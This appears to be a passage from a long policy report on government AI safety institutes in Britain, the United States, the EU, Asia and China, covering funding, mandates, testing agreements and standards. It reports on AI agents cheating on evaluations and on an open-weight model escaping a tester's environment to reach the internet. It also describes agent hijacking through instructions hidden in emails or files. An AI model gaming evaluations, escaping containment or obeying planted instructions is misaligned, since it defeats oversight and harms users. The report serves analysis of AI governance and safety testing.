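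The extra £120 million came less than two weeks after the reported reversal. The Treasury said it was for testing new systems, research and technical standards, but it came without any right to see models. The government announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab in the same package, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is separate from AISI, but Britain was increasing its reliance on the two companies whose newest models it had just been unable to test.

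Smaller sums in the package suggest what else the government thinks is worth studying. It set aside £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs, a question from the political economy part of Dafoe's agenda. That is a meaningful budget for a topic AISI covers only lightly, though it would take twelve years to add up to AISI's increase.

### Ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI on 13 October. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They put that evidence to representatives of four AI companies the same day, and then questioned AISI and senior officials.

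Five weeks later they published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praises AISI's work as invaluable and then lists ten gaps around it:

1. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No law gives the government access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release are too weak.
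5. Companies need not produce evidence of safety before a release.
6. They need not report incidents.
7. The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that no one can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Most of these gaps would remain even if AISI had ten times its staff. More research would help with verifying safety claims and judging evidence before a release, but the other gaps are mainly about authority. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and the public body disagree about whether a model is safe.

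The first gap shows most clearly in questions that measurement can't settle. AISI can estimate how much a model helps an inexperienced attacker, but not how much extra risk British people should accept in return for cheaper software or faster medical research. The committee says such decisions must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. These questions belong to Dafoe's third cluster, which AISI's agenda mostly left out. By 2026 MPs were asking a domestic version of them, because AISI had no one to tell it what to do with a bad test result.

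The committee suggests five approaches that would work together to fill the gaps: rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It doesn't expect a single law to be enough, and it leaves the government to explain how the approaches would fit together.

### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors warned the Prime Minister that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They thought it highly uncertain how far this would go. Their main conclusion, which they also called highly uncertain, was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

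Burnham read that passage aloud to a committee of senior MPs the next day, as the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows. The directors were blunter elsewhere in the letter. They told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Faisal, 2026), and that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

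The letter sounds much gloomier than the Trends Report of a year earlier, which described improving safeguards, but the two are compatible. The kind of safeguards AISI tests are meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, and they can improve even though nobody knows how to guarantee what the model itself will do. De Zoete and Burnikell's best-supported claim is that reliable evidence is missing, since looking for that evidence is AISI's job. They acknowledge that their forecast about control is a judgement.

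The letter probably gave a government that was already moving on AI a respectable scientific reason to do so in public. That is a useful way for AISI to inform the state, its first route to impact, but the letter is unlikely to have changed Burnham's mind. It arrived the day before he told MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI and proposed four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027: control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and using AI for good. He had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he said that he had taken considerable advice before speaking, including from the leading AI companies.

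His third principle, independent verification, could mean placing outside experts inside AI companies. AISI would be an obvious source of these experts, and the proposal fits its role as a technical partner. But verification is worth much less if a company can remove experts when it dislikes their findings.

### A regulator or a trusted tester

By October 2026, AISI was treading what Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, called "a delicate path" between companies and people who wanted regulation. Britain could add a regulator with legal powers or keep relying on an institute that companies trust.

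The best argument for a regulator is that cooperation tends to fail when it matters most. A company has little reason to withhold a model from testing if it expects the model to pass, but more if the results might delay a profitable release or embarrass it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good security reasons for redactions, but under a voluntary arrangement it decides what to redact. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

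In his October speech, Narayan compared AISI's era with that of the factory inspectors. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. The comparison illustrates well why governments need expertise. Perhaps unintentionally, it also shows a weakness in AISI's position, because the inspectors had a law to enforce and AISI's experts do not.

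There are also good reasons to keep AISI as it is. Engineers will probably speak more freely to a tester who can't fine their company. If AISI could punish companies, lawyers would sit in on the meetings, and companies might share only what the law required. AISI would lose some of the informal contact through which it learns about problems early. It also advises developers on how to fix their models, so as a regulator it would sometimes have to judge its own advice. As a regulator, it would also have had to investigate its own incident in the summer of 2026.

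AISI can also change its tests in an afternoon. If models' cyber abilities grow fivefold in a year, a test that Parliament wrote into law in 2025 would be close to useless now. Hogarth warned in 2024 that premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation. That was a fair worry when models could do much less, but the argument that regulation is premature gets weaker every year.

Trust also carries the risk that testers and companies become too close. In her letter, Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Clifford had been vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. Nothing suggests that this affected any of AISI's results, but a small country has few people who understand frontier AI, and the companies are keen to hire them.

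These arguments are mostly against making AISI itself the regulator, and are weaker against setting up a separate one. Britain already divides the work this way in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash, without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. The investigators have a legal right to the wreckage, so they don't depend on an airline's goodwill. Parliament could similarly give AISI a legal right to test models and give a separate regulator the power to stop a release.

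It would still have to decide how much AISI tells the regulator. If AISI passes on everything, companies will treat it as an arm of the regulator and become more guarded. If it passes on nothing, the regulator will have to repeat the tests, and Britain would need a second team of a hundred specialists after taking three years to assemble the first. Publishing the main results of every test would avoid the worst of both problems, but it would also reveal some weaknesses to attackers.

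A legal right of access might not have helped in September 2026. The most advanced models come mainly from American and Chinese companies, as the business committee acknowledges, and a British law can't oblige a company to defy its own government. Britain could refuse to let an untested model onto its market, but that threat would have some influence on a company that wants British customers and very little on a White House worried about its own networks.

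## How did the United States and other governments build their institutes?

The United States founded its institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain, but gave it much less money. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) and put it inside NIST. Biden's executive order had just called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems" (White House). NIST was a natural place to develop them because it has long experience of measurement and of writing voluntary standards. It doesn't regulate, so the institute could test models and publish advice but could not give companies orders.

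The US center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than twice the US center's annual budget in a single financial year.

### The first work plan and the testing agreements

In May 2024 the institute published a plan to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support the organisations working on them. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. NIST's early news list also includes draft guidance for developers on managing risks, and a test that the American and British institutes ran together on a model before its release.

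By 2026 Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed to testing too, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) explained that such agreements give testers privileged access to models before and after release, and that testers share their results with the company in confidence. The company also waives its terms of service so that testers may try to break the model's safeguards, which ordinary terms often forbid.

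All of these agreements are voluntary. If a company refuses, the American institute has no more power than AISI to compel it, though a company may find it harder to refuse its own government.

### The renaming, task by task

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A month later, Carvao's *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (2025) described the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. But according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely the same.

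Both accounts have some merit. The new tasks come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The older tasks come from the 2024 plan, the institute's early projects and a national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024.

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | Main government contact for testing and joint research |
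| Dangerous capabilities | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | The same three, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Autonomous AI | Malicious behaviour without human direction; AI that automates the building of dangerous models | Not mentioned |
| Guidance | Safety practices for developers | Security guidelines and voluntary standards |
| Harm to the public | Public safety, individual rights, synthetic content | Not mentioned |
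| Other agencies | A joint taskforce on national security testing | Joint evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies |
| Foreign AI | No stated task | Adversaries' capabilities, backdoors and influence; the state of international competition |
| Other countries | A network of safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad; American dominance of standards |

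The institute's testing of weapons and cyber capabilities barely changed, nor did its role as the companies' main contact. For anyone worried about extreme risks, the biggest loss is in the row on autonomous AI. The words "such as" still allow CAISI to study it, but "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for a danger that people want to catch before anyone can demonstrate it.

Some of that work returned as security research. CAISI studies agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. According to NIST, CAISI staff built an imitation of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and measured how often such attacks worked. They later automated the attacks with a program that creates variations of the most successful ones, because fixed tests tend to make models look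 safer than they are. They also published research on agents that cheat on evaluations to score higher. Hijacking is a conventional security problem with a human attacker, but cheating is much closer to Dafoe's worry about systems whose goals differ from ours. CAISI, however, treats cheating mainly as a threat to accurate measurement.

The questions about society did worse. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. Another part of NIST still worked on deepfakes as forensic evidence, through a project to help examiners recognise them in court cases. NIST also changed the scope of its consortium of outside organisations and dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name, as FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* reported.

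### What CAISI published

CAISI's main published model evaluations after the renaming were all of Chinese models. It reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July.

In its GLM report, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That puts Z.ai roughly six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. CAISI tracks such gaps over time on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task (NIST, 2026). If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points higher should solve about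 91% of them.

The report also says that GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. This offers limited protection, since anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

Dafoe's 2018 agenda asked how AI capability was distributed between countries, a question AISI did not take up. Through these evaluations, CAISI now studies it as an official task. CAISI measures only results, so organizations like CSET still study talent, data and computing power. Like CSET, CAISI does this work for the United States. Its focus areas in March 2026 were domestic adoption of AI, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

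CAISI has also written guidance useful to anyone who tests models. One draft covers how to run automated evaluations so that others can reproduce them, and other publications cover the statistics of evaluations and monitoring models after release. Of CAISI's work, this probably fits NIST's traditional strengths best.

In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public evaluation reports while agencies carried out a new executive order. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that the capacity to evaluate frontier AI would matter more as every industry adopted the technology (Budd, 2026).

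The pause was partial, since the GLM report appeared on 17 July. But by August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, was complaining that CAISI's latest reports left out how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, which the Action Plan had specifically asked it to study. In November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

Even before the pause, the public could learn more from CAISI about Chinese models than about American ones. One good reason is that Chinese companies release weights that anyone may test, while American companies show CAISI their models in confidence. Still, AISI has published trends across the models it tests under similar voluntary arrangements.

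### The order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order was a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected twelve days earlier, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

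1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberspace.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
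5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Every step is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorise licensing or compulsory clearance of models. The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, not before public release. The White House insisted on the same sequence that September, when it asked companies to withhold new models from AISI.

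CAISI has a small role, and the order doesn't name it. The three lead agencies must consult Commerce, through NIST's director, on the process as a whole, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult Commerce about the threshold. CAISI therefore has no guaranteed say in which models the threshold covers, even though it has the most experience of testing frontier models.

There are good reasons to keep the threshold secret, since publishing it could reveal what the NSA knows about attacking and defending networks. But outsiders can't check whether a secret threshold is sensible, and developers may struggle to plan for a test they can't see. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not be "covered". For risks like that, the government still depends on CAISI's agreements and other agencies' work.

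### Many agencies with a claim

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington, in which the people who know how to test frontier models have little power and the agencies with power have little experience of testing them. CAISI is the clearest case of expertise without power. Asia Society suggests several candidates for the agencies with power. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped to draft the June order and has tried to become the lead agency, although it usually works on network defence. The NSA has much more influence and more technical skill, but it is an intelligence agency with offensive work of its own. The Treasury has a small AI staff and a secretary who is close to the president.

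The Department of Energy is a partial exception to the gap. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could help someone build nuclear or radiological weapons. They also worked with Anthropic on software that recognises dangerous nuclear questions. A civilian institute could not easily have done these tests or built this software, because knowledge of weapons design is secret by law. CAISI does, however, chair a taskforce that includes the energy, defence and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

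Unstable leadership has left CAISI poorly placed to defend its role. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days, apparently because Burns had worked at Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since.

That October, Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026; Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). The announcement followed an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, 2026). CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation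 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI's reporting line may matter more than its name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the centre could soften its findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. The Associated Press report relies on anonymous sources, but the risk is real in any case, because a statement from the commerce secretary was enough to change the centre's tasks in 2025. Congress has considered making the centre's position more secure. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), gives CAISI a section of its own.

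Until the summer of 2026, CAISI had all four signs of uptake for measuring dangerous capabilities, so it was a full home for that item. It still has the programme, the staff and the money. Outsiders can't currently tell whether it is testing as before without disclosing it. If it is, the grade understates its work.

### A regulator in Brussels

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, has legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, and the office exercises them for the Commission.

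The office is closest to the third of the four international bodies that Dafoe imagined in 2018, one that could enforce the rules itself, though it covers only one region. The AI Act grew out of European product-safety law, so there is little reason to credit the agenda. The office applies an institutional design that politicians have already chosen, and nobody there has the job of asking whether a different one would be better.

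Most other governments built something smaller and without powers of compulsion.

| Body | Size | Mandate | Agenda items |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 100 staff, only some of them on frontier safety | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Assessing capabilities; enforcing safety rules |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Part of a university centre that began with S$50m | Research and testing methods | AI safety; measurement, including across languages |
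| Japan AI Safety Institute | A few dozen staff, inside a government IT agency | Coordinates ministries and writes guidance | Evaluation methods; standards |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | Funds academic research and directs government projects | AI safety |

Canada's budget averages about US$7 million a year, not far below CAISI's, although almost none of the companies that CAISI tests are Canadian. The institutes' hosts also differ. Singapore chose Nanyang Technological University, Japan chose an agency that already worked on software security, and Canada split its money between a research charity and its National Research Council. Each government mostly extended an existing organization, which was quick and cheap but gave the institutes little influence of their own.

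None of the three institutes can require access to an unreleased model. It makes sense for institutes of this size to work on methods everyone can use and on problems American testers are likely to neglect, such as whether safeguards work in Malay or Japanese.

### The network and its joint tests

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced an international network of institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its purpose was to agree on how to test models, so that one country could use another's results.

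In 2025 most of the members tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy. The models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers both varied with the language and the type of harm. A country therefore can't simply translate an English test and trust the score.

The network has since dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Measurement is work that all its members can still agree to do together. Under the new name, the network has published practices and open questions for testing, according to NIST.

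In July 2026 the British and American institutes, both members of the network, worked together outside it to test the cyber abilities of Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish it as open weights by the 27th (CAISI (2026)). The institutes had to work quickly because nobody could take the weights back once they were public.

One test used a simulated company network with a 32-step route from the first foothold to the final target. Given initial access, Kimi K3 completed the route in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. In a separate set of 41 tasks that required fully exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 completed none and the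 leading American models completed 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

One success in ten attempts shows that the attack is possible, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was also deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders. On the other hand, an attacker who has a copy of the model can try far more than ten times. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and in August, according to Khanna, it escaped another tester's environment and reached the open internet.

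### Singapore convenes the agenda writers

In 2018 Dafoe wrote a list of questions and hoped that governments would become interested. On 26 April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to write such a list. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), was published that May.

Eight scholars, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tsinghua University's Lan Xue, prepared a draft. The participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the organisers revised it several times to find points of broad agreement. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for Singapore's media and technology regulator. The contributors included staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes, France's equivalent and the EU AI Office, but nobody from the American institute.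 Several people mentioned earlier also took part, including Trager, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rajkumar and Alstott.

Governments were now writing the kind of document that they had previously only received, and researchers used these as sources too. Song and colleagues drew on AISI's list of priority research areas and NIST's guidelines on misuse, as well as earlier agendas by researchers, including the open problems of Reuel and colleagues.

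The consensus sorts its questions by when they arise. Risk assessment covers how to measure what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm, including through loss of control. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it that way and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring systems after release, intervening when something goes wrong and helping society withstand AI's effects.

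It also looks for research that rivals would have reason to share. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash hurts the whole industry. Song and colleagues think the same could apply to risk thresholds and some verification methods. This is a practical answer to Dafoe's question about how competitors might cooperate, though it works best for accidents. Governments have less reason to share a method for finding dangerous cyber capabilities, because it may help an attacker as much as a tester.

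The shift towards governments was partial. Academics wrote the first draft, contributors spoke for themselves and not for their employers, and the document came with no funding for its questions. Its scope was also much narrower than that of Dafoe's agenda. Song and colleagues limited it to technical research and explicitly excluded AI policy, which probably made agreement between 11 countries much easier. The list therefore left out questions about how to share AI's benefits, whose values should guide it and who should control it.

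## Which Chinese institutions took up frontier AI safety?

Chinese scholars helped write the Singapore Consensus, but when the international network of institutes first met in November 2024, China was not among its ten members. China had no national institute to send, though a few Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. In February 2025, eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. The association does little research of its own, so its members and a few outside organisations do most of China's work on frontier risks.

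### How research reaches a Chinese ministry

Chinese ministries have issued many rules on algorithms, chatbots and synthetic media, but no ministry specialises in judging the risks of frontier models. They depend on outside experts, many of them at universities. Professors often advise senior officials, and because university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, research tends to stay close to national priorities. Asia Society describes the Foreign Ministry as heavily dependent on outside experts, including Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). This gives the institute an audience in government, but the ministry has little power over AI inside China.

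Other experts already work for the state, including those at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT also helps to lead the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings together AI companies. Guests at the alliance's February 2026 meeting included CAICT's president, a deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department, and a former vice-minister who chairs the alliance's strategic committee, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Companies can therefore raise their views on technical rules with ministry officials at an industry meeting.

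Government-backed laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), do advanced AI research and study its risks. TC260, a standards committee under China's online content regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), turns some of this expertise into written guidance. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, is unusual among organisations working on frontier risk because it belongs to neither the state nor a university.

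### CnAISDA

Several groups wanted to become China's AI safety institute. In June 2024, Chinese scientists at a BAAI conference spoke warmly of the idea of such an institute, and in July the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival organisations then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment's study of CnAISDA. The government avoided choosing between the rivals by backing a network.

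The association's eight members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID, which sits under MIIT and coordinates industry associations, stands out because it had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the "development" in the association's name.

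Four people did much to build the association:

- *Andrew Yao* is a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.
- *Xue Lan* runs I-AIIG, advises the State Council (China's cabinet) and helped to draft the Singapore Consensus.
- *Fu Ying*, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, leads another Tsinghua centre. The association's website did not list her, but she became its main public voice.
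- *Zeng Yi*, of the Institute of Automation, has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

They launched CnAISDA on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. The founding document proposed six kinds of international cooperation, including agreement on red lines and help for countries with less capacity to govern AI. Its English and Chinese texts differ slightly. The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, whereas the Chinese one proposes only early warnings. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

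CnAISDA had no visible staff, research team or budget of its own when Singer and colleagues published in June 2025. They contrast it with AISI, which had about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) reported much the same, although by then an official from the state planning commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA. The association still had no website in Chinese, in keeping with its focus on foreign audiences.

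By 2026 the association's members were using it to discuss more technical work. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes an event the association held on 18 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain and the United States. Yao presented his team's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are. CnAISDA promised more research on evaluation and standards, but Asia Society still described it in mid-2026 as a network that does not test models.

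CnAISDA shows two of the four signs of uptake. It has a named programme and holds events, but it lacks staff and money of its own. At most, it has partly taken up the agenda's questions about international cooperation.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a losing bidder that Zeng also directs, looks more like a conventional institute. It is not a member. In February 2026 its researchers published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks. That November, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, formerly of FHI and CSER, led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

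### Tsinghua's institute and the case for cooperation

I-AIIG works mainly on international cooperation, which appears in Dafoe's agenda under both international security and ideal institutions. The institute runs a forum where Chinese and foreign experts discuss AI governance and takes part in "track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries.

Xue led the drafting of a 2024 working report that describes AI safety as a global public good, the economists' term for something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. If Chinese researchers find a better way to stop models from helping people make pathogens, Americans are safer too. But each country has a reason to let others pay, so a government that accepts the argument should want some agreement on sharing the work. In February 2025 Concordia AI, Carnegie and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative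 published their own report on the idea at a Paris seminar that I-AIIG co-hosted. Questions rarely pass so visibly between a Chinese institute and organisations that had already taken up parts of the 2018 agenda.

The argument has the same limit as the Singapore Consensus's comparison with Boeing and Airbus, because some safety tests would also help an attacker. It also doesn't show who should pay.

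The institute has moved a little towards measurement. At the July 2026 meeting, Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities. Dafoe wanted researchers to do this in 2018, and CAISI now does it for the United States.

### CAICT and the 17 companies

CAICT began working on AI risks before most of the Western institutes were founded. It published a framework for AI security in 2018, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Its evaluation platform, Fangsheng, tests models for gender bias, violent content and violations of "public order and morality". IAPS found that Fangsheng also seems to check whether models appeal for rights of their own, a small step towards addressing the risk, described in the agenda, of AI systems whose goals conflict with ours.

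CAICT's most important contribution is probably a set of voluntary commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed through AIIA on 24 December 2024. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models (including by having people attack them), protect data and infrastructure, allow some outside oversight, and do research on frontier safety. CAICT then asked them to report on their safety teams and evaluation data by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

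The promises closely resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. But the Seoul text emphasizes thresholds more, meaning the levels of risk at which a company must act. Without a threshold, a company can test a model, find a serious risk and release it anyway without breaking its promises.

It isn't clear how well the companies have complied. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul text had fulfilled it by October 2025, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the domestic commitments in July 2025. A reader replied beneath the article that this "second round" was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the first. The reader may be right about the second round, but the companies' own disclosures are weak evidence that they complied.

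In January 2026 CAICT followed up with *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance that sets out a framework for what companies should do in practice. CAICT argues that the industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel". It also concedes that AI is harder to test than ordinary software and that defences are still exploratory. The ministry's influence shows in how CAICT presents safety as something that helps the industry grow.

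### Standards that mention losing control

China has gone further than most countries in putting frontier risks into official technical plans. TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, which covered AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control as well as bias. In January 2025 the committee circulated a draft map of 24 current and future standards, including new ones for loss of control, alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), risk assessment and AI agents. MIIT's own standards committee proposed in March 2025 to finish standards on topics such as interpretability and agent safety within two to three years.

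TC260 published the second version of its framework in September 2025, adding principles for grading risks (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the new version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In May 2026, 350 people from more than 200 organisations met to discuss 16 proposed national standards (Trivium China, *China holds major AI safety standards meeting*, 2026).

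Frontier risks can drop out of a standard while it is being developed. IAPS gives the example of TC260's technical standard for testing generative AI. An early draft mentioned long-term risks such as deception and biological weapons, but when the committee began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft no longer mentioned them. Frontier risks seem more likely to stay in voluntary frameworks than in rules companies have to follow.

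### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory works on assessing AI capabilities and on AI safety, the subjects of Parts 2 and 3 of the 2018 agenda. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, along with the results of applying the framework to 18 Chinese and foreign models.

The framework combines three factors: where people use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. A model that can find software flaws is more dangerous if criminals can run it without supervision than if a company monitors every user. A "red line" is an outcome nobody should accept, and a "yellow line" is an early warning. Developers may deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring, but they need stronger safeguards in the yellow zone and should suspend development, deployment or both in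 the red zone.

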